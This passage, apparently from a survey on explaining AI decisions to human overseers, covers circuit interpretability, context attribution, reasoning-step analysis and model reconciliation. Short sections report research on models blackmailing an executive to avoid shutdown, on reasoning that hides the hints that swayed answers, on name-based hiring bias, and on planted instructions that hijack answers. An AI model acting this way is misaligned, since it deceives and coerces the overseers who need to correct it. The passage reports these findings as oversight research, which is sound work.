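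However, each circuit took a researcher about a day, even though the researchers had chosen tasks that looked simple. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. To try to get round this, they trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with a translation between the two at every layer. When they changed the sparse model's "double or single" signal and translated the change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to choose the wrong quotation mark. These results are preliminary and cover two tasks.

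A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights can be explained individually, a far larger fraction than in ordinary models. This could eventually let people read a circuit without first choosing a task.

### Proving that a circuit works

ACDC and the OpenAI method both test a circuit on a sample of prompts, so it may fail on the next one. The verifiers that prove a set of inputs sufficient can also prove that a circuit matches its network over a whole range of inputs. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, require that

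|circuit(z) − network(z)| ≤ δ, for every input z within distance ε of the chosen cases

The method joins the network to a copy of the circuit, feeds both the same input, and uses the verifier to check whether the outputs can ever differ by more than δ. The search uses the same deletion procedure as before. The table compares this method with a version that only tests samples. The units are neurons for the digits and image filters for the rest.

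| Task | Units in circuit, sampled | Share that hold over the range | Units in circuit, proven | Seconds for the proven circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 12.6 | 19% | 15.8 | 612 |
| Small photographs | 16.5 | 47% | 19.2 | 2,971 |
| Traffic signs | 28.9 | 28% | 29.6 | 991 |
| Aircraft taxiing | 5.8 | 10% | 6.8 | 180 |

All the proven circuits hold over the range, but they contain between one and three extra units on average. The main drawback is that proving takes longer than sampling, which took less than a second. As with the proofs about inputs, these proofs work only for small networks so far.

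The replacement values for the units outside the circuit can also vary over a range. Only between 33 and 63 per cent of the circuits found using zeros or averages passed when checked over such a range.

Proving that a circuit is minimal is harder than for inputs. Fixing one more input never makes a sufficient set insufficient, but adding a component to a circuit can break it, because components can cancel each other. Hadad and colleagues illustrate this with a toy network that has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1. Its six components are combined with "exclusive or", under which two equal values cancel out:

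| Component | Value |
|---|---|
| v₁ | x₂ |
| v₂ and v₃ | x₁ each |
| v₄ and v₅ | x₁ exclusive-or x₂ each |
| v₆ | 0 |

The pairs cancel, so the network outputs x₂, as it would with v₁ alone. But if the deletion procedure tries the components in order, it can remove only v₆. Removing v₂ by itself leaves v₃ with nothing to cancel it, and the same problem arises for the other paired components. The procedure stops with five components because removing any one of them would break the circuit, although v₁ alone is enough.

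Hadad and colleagues proved that this cannot happen under two conditions. The circuit must match the network over a range of inputs and a range of replacement values at least as wide, and any mixture of the possible replacement values must itself be possible. Adding components then never breaks a working circuit, so one pass of deletion gives a subset-minimal circuit, though it may not be the smallest. For example, in the toy network, v₂ and v₄ together also produce x₂, but neither can do so alone.

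### Several circuits for the same behaviour

The toy network therefore has at least two subset-minimal circuits that share no components. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for such alternatives in trained networks small enough to check exhaustively. One network, which computed "exclusive or" with two hidden layers of three neurons each, contained 85 circuits that reproduced its answers perfectly. Each circuit could be read as a series of logical steps in 536 different ways on average, giving more than 45,000 explanations in total.

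Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of explanations from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one explanation. A larger network was trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, and the search found 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers.

These counts overstate the disagreement because they include circuits that aren't minimal. A working circuit with one useless connection added counts as another circuit. But useless connections don't explain the different readings of a single circuit. Those readings assign different logical steps to the same neurons, and the usual tests can't distinguish between them.

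Large models also have alternative circuits. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports, in its review of earlier work, that several circuits in the language model Llama-2 7B produce the answer at the same time. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that circuits with little overlap can reproduce the same behaviour. The number of possible circuits grows so quickly with model size that some very different ones must give almost the same scores. If the model's preferred answer leads by a clear margin, these small differences in score don't change which answer it prefers.

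By this argument, a confident model should have more alternatives, since a wider margin tolerates larger differences. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* tested every subset of selected groups of neurons and found that alternatives were common when the model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident. The two results don't strictly conflict, because they concern different kinds of circuit, but the proof is a poor predictor of how many alternatives a particular answer will have.

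Méloux and colleagues point out that an explanation may not need to be unique if it only has to predict what the model will do or help people control it. The bracket circuit was useful because it predicted a failure, whether or not other circuits exist. Uniqueness matters more to an overseer who wants to know whether a decision depended on something improper, because two circuits might both reproduce the decision when only one of them uses the applicant's age.

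### Searching for the whole family

*Minimal Witness Reinforcement Learning* (Tsui, Ye and colleagues, 2026) trains a program to find all the subset-minimal circuits instead of one. The program proposes groups of circuits, and the only information it gets about each circuit is whether it works. The method rewards each circuit for what the group would lose without it, because rewarding every working circuit would encourage needlessly large ones, and penalising size would make the program propose the smallest circuit repeatedly.

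Suppose a behaviour needs either component A, or B and C together, and the program proposes the circuits {A}, {A, B} and {B, C}, all of which work. The group's score is the probability that a random set, which includes each component with probability 0.7, contains at least one of these circuits. Here the score is 0.847.

| Circuit left out | Score of the other two | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| {A} | 0.637 | 0.210 |
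| {A, B} | 0.847 | 0 |
| {B, C} | 0.700 | 0.147 |

The set {A, B} gets no reward because every set that contains it also contains {A}. The other two sets each get a reward, which encourages the program to keep proposing them. On logical formulas with about 18 known minimal sets each, the program found about 12, while the best of the other learning methods found about 4.

Tsui and colleagues then applied it to Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model with 476 heads and MLPs, on multiple-choice questions from ten school and professional subjects. A circuit counted as working if replacing everything outside it moved the model's probabilities less than 20 per cent as far as replacing everything. The program found 8.9 circuits per subject on average, where ACDC returns one. The researchers show the complete results for three subjects:

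| Circuits found | Median size | Components used by any circuit | Components in every circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 55 | 189 | 7 |
| 10 | 67 | 230 | 15 |
| 8 | 49 | 136 | 10 |

For the subject with 14 circuits, suppose a search returned only one circuit, with 55 components. Every known circuit would need 7 of those components, while each of the other 48 would be missing from at least one other circuit. An overseer who saw only the returned circuit couldn't tell which components were which. It could accurately be described as "a circuit that can reproduce the answers", but not as "the circuit that produces them". Several of these circuits may contribute at once in the intact model.

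The family matters if the overseer wants to stop a behaviour. In the example with A, B and C, someone who knew only about {B, C} might disable B and expect the behaviour to stop, but A would keep it going.

The families may be incomplete, because the program missed about a third of the known sets in the logical formulas. A component now listed as shared might be absent from a circuit the program missed. Components in this model also cancel each other's effects. When the researchers added random components to working circuits, 83 per cent of the enlarged circuits failed the test. They therefore checked only that no single component could be removed. In the toy network, that check would have accepted a circuit of five components where one was enough.

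The circuits also matched the full model much less closely on new questions. They were scored on a scale where 1 means the circuit behaves like the full model and 0 means it does no better than replacing everything. A circuit had to score at least 0.8 on the questions used to find it, but on new questions from the same subject the average was 0.38. ACDC's circuits scored about the same. Much of each circuit may therefore reflect the particular questions used in the search rather than how the model handles the subject.

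## Finding the passages and reasoning steps behind a language model's answer

Language models often answer questions from documents such as loan files or medical guidelines, and many write out their reasoning before they answer. An overseer can read such documents without anyone labelling their parts first, whereas the parts of a circuit need labels. But the document and the reasoning can each run to thousands of words, so an explanation has to pick out the few sentences that affected the answer.

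### Deleting sentences at random

Context attribution is the search for the parts of the supplied text that led a model to make a particular statement. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, do this in four steps:

1. Split the documents into sentences.
2. Delete a random set of sentences, giving each an even chance of removal, and calculate how probable the model's original answer is given what remains. Repeat this, for example 32 times.
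3. Convert the probabilities to log-odds and fit a linear model to them. It gives each sentence a score and predicts the log-odds by adding up a constant and the scores of the remaining sentences. A penalty on the scores makes most of them zero.
4. Show the overseer the sentences with the highest scores.

In one example, 32 deletions were enough for a text of 98 sentences. The method can work with fewer deletions than sentences because an answer usually depends on only a few of the sentences.

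Random deletion also helps when two sentences contain the same fact. Suppose a bank's language model concludes that an applicant earns enough for a loan. The salary appears in both a letter from the employer and a payslip. A third sentence gives the applicant's address, which doesn't affect the conclusion.

| Salary sentences left in the file | Probability of the answer | Log-odds (natural) |
|---|---|---|
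| letter and payslip | 95% | 2.94 |
| letter only | 95% | 2.94 |
| payslip only | 95% | 2.94 |
| neither | 5% | −2.94 |

Leave-one-out would give both the letter and the payslip an impact of zero, as it did with the two positive disease tests. But across all the combinations, the log-odds average 2.94 when the letter is present and zero when it is absent. The letter's score in the linear model is the difference, 2.94, before the penalty shrinks it a little. The payslip gets the same score and the address gets zero, so the loan officer sees both sources of the salary.

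An officer could still easily misread the scores by thinking that removing the letter alone would lower the log-odds by 2.94, when it would have no effect. The two scores add up to about 5.9, which is how much the log-odds fall if both sentences are removed. Repetition also lowers the scores. With five copies of the salary, a random deletion removes all five only once in 32 times on average, and each copy's score falls to 0.37. The penalty might then reduce all five scores to zero.

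Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, argue that repeated text should earn no extra credit, because a reader may mistake copies of one claim for independent sources. Their score measures how much information a passage adds about the output when the rest of the text is known. In their example, two people give someone the same directions, and the first should get the credit and the second almost none. However, they prove that two exact copies both score zero, so the loan officer might see neither the letter nor the payslip. Grouping the copies and showing the salary once, with a note of where else it appears, would be more useful.

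### Causing an answer and supporting it

A sentence can cause an answer without supporting it, as when the file gives the applicant's earnings over two years and the model mistakes the figure for an annual salary. Cohen-Wang and colleagues call a passage "contributive" if it causes a statement and "corroborative" if it supports one. ContextCite looks for causes, so it should lead the officer to the misread sentence, whereas a search for support might find nothing.

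When someone has tampered with the documents, an overseer also needs to know which passages caused the answer. When the researchers planted instructions that successfully changed a model's answer, ContextCite ranked the planted text first more than 95 per cent of the time. They also asked Llama-3-8B, a small open model, whether the top-ranked sentences supported its own answer. With only those sentences, it distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than it did with the whole text.

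A passage can also support an answer without appearing to cause it, because the model may already know the fact from training. In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) tested this by training three open models further on a set of cybersecurity documents. Each of their 1,987 multiple-choice questions came with three passages from those documents and three from documents left out of the extra training. They compared how four attribution methods ranked the passages before and after the training. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings, agreement was only between 0.34 and 0.56. The passages still supported the same answers, but the models no longer needed some of them.

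The model's memory acts as another copy of the passage. Random deletion solved the salary example because it sometimes removed both copies, but it can't remove a fact from the model's memory. A passage can therefore score low either because it is irrelevant or because the model already has its information in memory. An overseer who discards low-scoring passages may lose the best evidence for the answer.

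Trinh and colleagues also adapted the four methods to identify which passages came from the training documents. The best method was right 52 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. This result is harder to interpret because the labels record where a passage came from, not whether the model used it. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) used classifiers to infer whether an answer came from memory or from the supplied text. When either source would have been enough, the classifier attributed 87.1 per cent of answers to the text. So the models that Trinh and colleagues tested may have been reading many of the passages labelled as memory.

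Their data also show that a good selection can be sufficient without being necessary. Before the extra training, the top three passages chosen by the best method improved the largest model's accuracy as much as the full text did. Removing those three lost only 44 per cent of the improvement, because the other three passages could partly replace them.

### Cheaper attribution

Running a model 32 times to explain one answer takes a lot of computation. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) reduces this by using the attention weights that the model computes anyway. A simple average of these weights is unreliable because only some attention heads have weights that reflect what the answer depends on. The paper's method, AT2, learns how much to rely on each head by comparing the weights with the effects of actually deleting text.

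Once trained, AT2 explains a new answer in less than half the time of one run of the model, with accuracy comparable to that of rerunning the model at least 32 times with different text deleted. Training takes about 64,000 runs, so AT2 saves computation overall only after explaining roughly 2,000 answers. It can also find the earlier sentences in a model's written reasoning that influenced the final answer.

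Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, estimate the effect of deleting each token separately. Measuring each effect directly takes 10,000 runs of the model for a text of 10,000 tokens. Their method instead starts from the gradient, which gives the model's sensitivity to every token at once, and calculates how the gradient changes in random combinations of tokens. The number of runs this takes does not depend on the length of the text, but it slightly more than doubles when the permitted error is halved. They proved that no method with the same kind of access to the model can do substantially better.

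The guarantee assumes that complicated interactions between tokens have small effects, and a test on a model with about a billion parameters was consistent with this. But the method is only a faster way to estimate leave-one-out effects, so it would still give the letter and the payslip a score of zero.

In long conversations with AI agents, the search for sources needs to be repeated, because an agent's final message may depend on its own earlier summary, which in turn depends on a document it opened at the start. *Tokengeist* (2026) reports that one pass of ContextCite over such conversations recovered 41.6 per cent of the original sources for one model. Repeating the search on each source it found raised this to 85.7 per cent.

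### The smallest group of passages that verifies a claim

An overseer who only wants to know whether a claim is true needs evidence for it and may not care what caused the model to make it. *Minimal Evidence Group Identification for Claim Verification* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a method for finding the smallest group of sentences that fully supports a claim. A language model first judges whether each sentence supports the claim fully, partly or not at all. If no single sentence is enough, the method combines partly supporting sentences into pairs, then threes, and so on, stopping at the first size where a group fully supports the claim.

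Unlike the deletion algorithm, this search tries smaller groups before larger ones, so it finds a smallest group if the model's judgements are right and the program hasn't wrongly ruled out a combination. But there can be many combinations to check, and Li and colleagues proved that checking them is NP-hard. They consider the method too slow for everyday use.

The program's groups of sentences exactly matched one marked by human annotators 64 per cent of the time for claims from Wikipedia and 59 per cent for scientific claims. When the researchers asked the same language model directly for a minimal group, the figures were 46 and 24 per cent. For the Wikipedia claims, asking directly also produced longer groups, averaging 6.8 sentences compared with the program's 1.3. Some of the groups that didn't match may still be valid, since annotators rarely list every valid group.

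*User-Centric Evidence Ranking for Attribution and Fact Verification* (Alt, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) ranks all the sentences and lets the reader stop when satisfied. If the program misjudges what is sufficient, the reader can continue down the list. The table gives the sizes of the smallest sufficient groups in the paper's three collections, and figures from *MiniVer-V* (2026), which covers claims about short videos.

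| Claims | Units to choose from | Units in the smallest group |
|---|---|---|
| Edited Wikipedia sentences | 12.8 | 1.3 |
| Wikipedia claims checked against web pages | 41.8 | 2.0 |
| Claims that combine several articles | 34.0 | 2.8 |
| Short videos | 28.3 | 3.7 |

These averages are based on human annotation, so they show how short an explanation could be, but a program may not find one that short. When GPT-4o, a 2024 model, chose one sentence at a time, it put a smallest sufficient group first for 62.9 per cent of claims. On half of the data, OpenAI's later o3 reached 79.4 per cent, compared with 73.0 per cent for GPT-4o.

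Ranking sentences gets harder when a claim needs more of them as evidence. Alt and colleagues give a ranking a score of 1 if the reader doesn't have to read any extra sentences and 0.5 if the reader has to read one. GPT-4o averaged 0.94 on claims that needed one sentence and 0.51 on those that needed three or more. A user study with five people found that readers stopped soon after they had enough evidence.

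Some claims have no short justification. In *MiniVer-V*, the annotators needed 3.3 units on average for claims the evidence supported and 4.6 for claims it couldn't settle. Strictly, a few passages can't prove that evidence is missing, because it might be in the passages left out.

### Regenerating the reasoning from a chosen sentence

Deleting a sentence from a model's finished reasoning is a poor test of its importance, because the model wrote everything after it with that sentence in view. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, instead let the model write the rest again:

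1. Cut the reasoning just before the chosen sentence, have the model continue from there 100 times, and record the final answers.
2. Keep only the continuations that begin with a sentence of clearly different meaning.
3. Have the model continue another 100 times from just after the chosen sentence.
4. Measure how far apart the two sets of answers are, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence.

They applied this to a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek. They chose ten difficult maths problems that the model solved between 25 and 75 per cent of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect response to each. The responses averaged 144 sentences.

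Sentences that set out a plan, expressed doubt or went back on an earlier step affected the answer most. Recalled facts and calculations mattered less, although calculations were the most common kind of sentence. An older test, which interrupts the model and forces it to answer immediately, rates calculations as the most important. It doesn't detect the influence of the plan that led the model to do the calculation.

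In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first reasoned that each of the five digits takes four binary digits, for a total of 20, but the first 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three. In its thirteenth sentence, the model decided to convert the number to decimal and then to binary, which eventually gave the correct answer, 19. The share of correct answers rose sharply at this sentence, even though it contained no result. The older test measured no benefit from it, because the model still couldn't answer correctly if interrupted there.

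Bogdan and colleagues compared these results with two measures based on attention. One finds the sentences that certain attention heads focus on, and the other blocks attention to a sentence and measures the effect on later ones. The rank correlations with the regeneration results were only about 0.2. All the measures pick out some sentences as especially important, but an overseer might see a different selection from each. Regeneration also takes a lot of computation, since testing every sentence of a 144-sentence response would require about 14,400 continuations.

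Another difficulty is that the model may replace a sentence but return to the same idea later. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) therefore regenerate repeatedly until the idea no longer appears in the rest of the reasoning, and then measure the effect. They used a fictional scenario in which an AI model about to be shut down can blackmail the executive responsible. For each of four models, they studied 20 responses that ended in blackmail.

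Under the simpler measure, all kinds of sentence seemed about equally important. Under the stricter one, plans stood out, such as a proposal to email the executive and threaten to expose his affair. Sentences about self-preservation had almost no effect, even when a model wrote that its survival came before ethics. They were also the easiest to remove, taking between one and four attempts. An overseer who saw only the most alarming sentence would probably misunderstand what led to the blackmail. Macar and colleagues call these findings suggestive rather than definitive, since a model's internal processing may differ from what it writes.

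Researchers found that inserting a sentence they had written, or one taken from another response, usually changed the model's decision much less than a sentence with a similar meaning that the model generated at that point. The model often ignored the inserted sentence or soon overrode it. A test that relies on such edits can therefore make an important reasoning step look unimportant.

### Whether models name what influenced them

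Overseers could save a lot of work by reading the model's stated reasons if those reasons were faithful. Researchers test faithfulness by adding a hint to a question, such as a remark that a professor favours answer B. If the hint changes the model's answer, they check whether its stated reasoning mentions the hint.

*Lie to Me* (2026) did this with 12 models. In 10,276 cases where a hint influenced the answer, the reasoning acknowledged the hint 69.7 per cent of the time. Individual models ranged from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. DeepSeek's older R1 scored 74.8 per cent.

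These figures depend on how the reasoning is judged. They come from a language model that read it, while a second, two-stage method gave an average of 82.6 per cent. By either measure, an overseer can't conclude that something had no influence just because the model's reasoning doesn't mention it. The study also covers only hints that researchers planted, and in ordinary use nobody knows in advance what to look for.

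Macar and colleagues examined how a hint influences a model's answer when the model doesn't mention it. They took 40 multiple-choice questions on which a hint toward a wrong answer had made that answer at least 10 percentage points more common. For each question, they chose a response that gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They copied the beginning of its reasoning into a prompt without the hint and had the model continue 100 times. The more sentences they copied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. The increase was usually gradual, with no single sentence responsible for most of it.

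The hint therefore seems to bias many small choices, such as which fact to recall or whether to reconsider. The word "Wait", which often marks a change of mind, appeared 30 per cent less often in the responses when there was a hint. A short list of influential sentences can't explain an answer like this well, because the hint is missing from the reasoning and its effects are spread throughout.

Something similar happened when Qwen3-8B, a small open model, decided whether to interview job applicants. The researchers changed only the name on each of eight résumés. On average, differences in which statements the model made accounted for 77.5 per cent of the gap in decisions between a name typical of a Black woman and one typical of a white man. The effect was statistically significant for five of the eight résumés. Statements that the applicant was overqualified, for example, made rejection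 more likely. A recruiter who read one such response would see an ordinary professional reason, and could detect the name's influence only by comparing many responses.

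## Fitting an explanation to what the overseer already knows

Suppose a hospital's program advises against an operation because of three facts:

1. The patient takes drug D.
2. D thins the blood.
3. Thin blood rules out this operation.

The conclusion depends on all three facts, so a method that looks only at the program's reasoning can't leave any of them out. But a surgeon who has read the patient's chart and knows the dangers of bleeding needs only the second fact. The pharmacist who dispensed D knows the first two and needs only the third. An anaesthetist who wrongly believes that the patient stopped taking D last week already knows the second and third, so the program has to point out that the patient still takes D.

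Each of these overseers needs only one sentence, but each needs a different one, which is useless to the other two. Listing all three facts would work for everyone and add little reading here, but a longer chain might have dozens of links, most of them familiar to any given overseer.

### The fewest changes to the overseer's model

Model reconciliation is a method for finding what a particular person is missing. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017) developed it in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* for robots that plan a sequence of actions. A planning model describes the starting situation, the goal and the available actions, including each action's requirements, effects and cost. The best plan reaches the goal at the lowest total cost. The robot plans with one model, M_R, and the human judges the plan with another, M_H, which may have gaps or mistakes.

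Write C(π, M) for the cost of plan π according to model M, and C*(M) for the cost of the cheapest plan in M. A plan that wouldn't work according to M has infinite cost. The robot's plan is the best one in its own model, so C(π, M_R) = C*(M_R), but it may look wasteful or impossible in M_H. An explanation E is a set of corrections, each of which brings one detail of M_H into line with M_R. It is complete if

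C(π, M_H + E) = C*(M_H + E)

The minimal explanation is the complete one with the fewest corrections.

For example, a robot called Fetch has to carry a block to another place. It plans to pick up the block, tuck in its arm, move, and put the block down. It can topple over if it moves with its arm out or its torso raised, so its model requires a tucked arm and a lowered torso before any move. Tucking the arm also lowers the torso. The human knows none of this and thinks tucking the arm is a waste of time. The robot can explain its plan just by telling the human that moving requires a tucked arm, without mentioning its torso.

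### Explanations that later facts can't undo

A minimal explanation can stop working when the human learns something else that is true. Suppose the human finds out that Fetch must also lower its torso before moving, but still doesn't know that tucking the arm lowers the torso. The plan now looks as if it will fail, because it has no separate step for that.

The same could happen to the surgeon, who hears that D thins the blood and accepts the advice, then reads that D has an antidote. The program had ruled out the antidote as too slow, but its explanation omitted this because the surgeon hadn't thought of an antidote. The surgeon now has good reason to suspect that the program overlooked something.

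Chakraborti and colleagues therefore define a stronger version, the minimally monotonic explanation. It must make the plan the best one and keep it the best, whichever of the remaining differences the human learns about later. For Fetch this takes two corrections: moving requires a lowered torso, and tucking the arm lowers it. The correction that was enough before isn't one of them. (With only these two, lowering the torso without tucking the arm would look just as good as the robot's plan. The definition requires only that no other plan is cheaper, so the human might still wonder about the arm.)

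The stronger version is never shorter, because it has to meet the original condition and also cover any later discovery that could upset the plan. The table compares the two versions on four problems of each kind. The "human" models are copies of the robot's model with parts deleted at random.

| Problems | Differences between the models | Corrections, minimal | Corrections, stronger | Seconds, minimal | Seconds, stronger |
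|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking blocks | 10 | 2–3 | 3–5 | 12–127 | 305–1,101 |
| Planetary rover | 10 | 1–2 | 1–2 | 13–105 | 2,018–3,801 |
| Logistics | 5 | 4–5 | 4–5 | 71–100 | 9–14 |

In the rover problems, the stronger guarantee did not lengthen the explanation, but finding an explanation that met it took over half an hour. In the logistics problems, almost every difference mattered, so both versions of the explanation had to include most of them. The search time grows exponentially with the number of differences. In a separate test on one block problem, the search for a minimal explanation took 18 seconds with three differences and almost two hours with ten.

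### Facts in a knowledge base

*On Exploiting Hitting Sets for Model Reconciliation* (Vasileiou, Previti and Yeoh, 2021) extends the method from plans to any conclusion that follows logically from a knowledge base, which is a list of facts and rules. When a conclusion follows from the system's knowledge base but not from the overseer's, the program looks for the smallest set of the system's facts that the overseer would need to add to reach it. If the two knowledge bases contradict each other, the program first removes as few of the overseer's beliefs as it can to resolve the conflict. For the anaesthetist, this means dropping "the patient stopped taking D" before adding "the patient takes D".

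To see how the search works, suppose the program has a second argument against the operation. The patient's platelet count is low (fact 4), and a low count rules out the operation (fact 5). The surgeon knows neither of these facts and still doesn't know fact 2.

1. The program checks whether the conclusion follows if it tells the surgeon nothing. It doesn't, so the program finds a minimal set of facts that would block the conclusion if it withheld them all, such as {2, 4}. The explanation must include at least one of these.
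2. It tries one of them, say fact 4. The conclusion still doesn't follow, and the program finds another blocking set, {2, 5}.
3. Only fact 2 is in both sets. The program tries it, the conclusion follows, and the search ends.

The resulting explanation is as small as possible because every candidate is as small as the blocking sets found so far allow. The search is still very slow in the worst case, because deciding whether an explanation of a given size exists is among the hardest problems in Σ₂ᴾ, as it was for smallest sufficient sets. In planning problems, the method was much faster than the earlier search when explanations were long or the two models differed a lot.

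The shortest explanation can rely on one of the overseer's false beliefs. Suppose an overseer knows only fact 3 and wrongly believes that nobody over 70 may have this operation. "The patient is 72" would convince them, although the program's real argument takes two facts. The overseer would agree with the program for a reason the program never used. Vasileiou and colleagues describe a variant that avoids this by requiring the whole argument to come from the system's knowledge base. An overseer who has to judge the system's reasoning needs this variant, even when the resulting explanation is longer.

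### Tests with people

In a follow-up paper with the same main title, *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) tested the idea in a simulated search after a disaster. A robot inside a building knows where rubble has blocked or opened a route, while the commander outside has an out-of-date map.

In the first study, 22 students played the robot and each explained 12 plans by marking changes on the commander's map. Those asked only to show that the plan was correct and the best available mostly marked every difference, perhaps because the maps had few differences and there was no time limit. Those who were also asked to use as little information as possible mostly gave minimal explanations. This suggests that people can produce minimal explanations, though these students mostly didn't unless asked.

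In the second study, 27 people played the commander and judged whether the robot's plans were the best possible or merely workable. They gained 50 points for a right answer, lost 20 for a wrong one and lost 5 for asking for an explanation. Most of those who asked for an explanation judged the plan correctly. They also did well when the explanation showed only that a plan would work. But every plan was workable, so the results don't show whether such explanations help people catch a plan that would fail.

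A robot can also avoid explaining itself by doing what the commander expects, but in this study that led to plans with a much higher cost. The robot's own best plans had an average cost of 5.5 and needed 2.5 corrections to explain, while the plans that matched the commander's map had a cost of 16 and needed no corrections. Compromise plans had a cost of 8.5 and needed one correction.

A problem can also have several minimal explanations, which are equally good under the theory. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2020), in *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making*, cite evidence that users don't value them equally, so counting corrections isn't enough to choose which one to show.

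### What the reader considers possible

Philosophers had already made explanation depend on the person receiving it. In *Knowledge in Flux* (1988), Peter Gärdenfors defined it relative to an epistemic state, meaning everything a person believes and how strongly. An explanation is something the person doesn't already know that would have made the event seem more probable to them before they learned it had happened. In one of his examples, a man has lung cancer after years of working with asbestos. Someone who knows about his job but not the danger of asbestos needs to hear about the danger, while someone who already knows the danger needs to hear about the job.

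Raising the probability isn't enough, however. A falling barometer makes a storm more probable but doesn't explain it. Urszula Chajewska and Joseph Halpern, in *Defining Explanation in Probabilistic Systems* (1997), therefore combined Gärdenfors's approach with a causal model. Halpern and Judea Pearl later gave a stricter definition in *Causes and Explanations* (2005). It starts from the set of situations that a person considers possible, and has four main conditions:

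- The event to be explained happens in all of these situations.
- The explanation is a cause of the event in every one of these situations where the explanation is true.
- No smaller part of the explanation would do the same job.
- The explanation is true in some of these situations and false in others, so the person neither knows it already nor has ruled it out.

The explanation can also include part of the causal model, such as "D thins the blood", if the person doesn't know how the causes work.

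The fourth condition excludes the explanation the anaesthetist needs. Someone who is certain that the patient stopped taking D has ruled out every situation in which the patient still takes it, so "the patient takes D" can't be an explanation for them under this definition. Model reconciliation handles this case better because it can correct a belief as well as add missing information.

Alexander Jung and Pedro Nardelli, in *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Personalized Explainable Machine Learning* (2020), measure how much an explanation would tell a particular user. Let ŷ be the model's prediction, e a possible explanation and u a summary of the user's background, such as the user's own guesses. They choose the explanation that maximises

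I(e; ŷ | u)

This is the conditional mutual information, the average amount by which learning e reduces the uncertainty about ŷ for someone who already knows u.

For example, suppose a risk score is 3A + 2B, where A and B are independent, normally distributed measurements with a variance of 1. A contributes 9 to the variance of the score and B contributes 4, so A is the better explanation for someone who knows neither. Now suppose a doctor's examination gives an estimate that has a correlation of 0.9 with A. This leaves 19 per cent of A's variance unknown, which contributes only 1.7 to the variance of the score, so B is now more informative. However, the measure assumes that the user can work out what B implies for the score. A doctor who has never heard of B would learn much less from it than the measure predicts.

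Bayesian teaching chooses examples instead of facts. Patrick Shafto and colleagues developed it from a model of how teachers help learners. The program contains a simulated learner and favours the examples that would make this learner most confident of the right answer:

P(examples | target) ∝ P_learner(target | examples) × P(examples)

Suppose a program approves an operation if a patient's clotting score, from 1 to 10, is at least 6. A simulated learner doesn't know the cut-off and initially considers all ten scores equally likely. A refusal at 3 and an approval at 9 leave six possible cut-offs, so the learner gives the right one a probability of 1/6. A refusal at 5 and an approval at 6 leave only the right one, so the program shows that pair. These examples would mislead someone who thought the patients' ages explained the different decisions, because the program chose them for a learner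 that considers only clotting-score cut-offs.

In *Mitigating Belief Projection in Explainable AI via Bayesian Teaching* (2021), Yang and colleagues tested the method on people predicting how an image classifier would label pictures. Without help, participants expected the classifier to agree with them. Seeing examples chosen by the method made them better at predicting the classifier's answers, including its mistakes.

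### Guessing what the overseer knows

All these methods need a description of what the reader believes, which the system usually has to estimate. But the basic form of model reconciliation, as *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) describes it, assumes the user's model is known.

A wrong guess about what the overseer knows can make the explanation useless. If the program mistakes the anaesthetist for the surgeon, it explains that D thins the blood. The anaesthetist already knows this but still thinks the patient has stopped taking D, and so may go ahead with the operation. Including a familiar fact adds only a sentence, which is a much smaller problem than omitting a fact the overseer needs. The risk grows with each omission. If a program leaves out ten necessary facts, each with an independent 95 per cent chance of being familiar, the chance that the overseer knows all ten is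 only about 60 per cent.

Sreedharan, Olmo and colleagues (2019) point out in *Model-Free Model Reconciliation* that a system that allows for several possible user models, instead of one, has to question the user at length or give enough information to cover all the possibilities. They propose learning directly which messages help. Their example is a warehouse robot that takes a detour to a station, either to recharge or to have a fragile box inspected. They trained a simple model, a decision tree, to predict whether a user would understand each of the robot's moves after seeing a given set of messages. The program then looks for a set of messages that keeps both the communication effort and the number of puzzling moves low.

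The researchers recruited 45 people online and dropped seven who found nothing puzzling even before any explanation. The decision tree trained on the other 38 had an average cross-validation score of 0.935. It also produced an explanation shorter than the formal minimum. The full explanation has two parts: the box is fragile, and fragile boxes need inspection at the station. The tree predicted that the second part would be enough, because people would work out that the box must be fragile.

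Leaving out what people can infer is risky when their job is to catch mistakes. A doctor who reads "D thins the blood, which rules out surgery" will infer that the patient takes D. If the program has mixed up two patients, a full explanation would have stated that this patient takes D, and the doctor might have checked that against the chart. The tree also learned from what people call understandable, which may differ from what they understand. The method doesn't require the messages to be true, so a system could use the same predictions to persuade.

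The study avoided much of the guessing by giving all participants the same background facts and a short test on them. Real overseers vary more in what they know. Sreedharan and colleagues suggest sorting users into groups with a separate model for each, but the system would still have to work out which group a new user belongs to.

### Overseers who know the facts but can't see what follows

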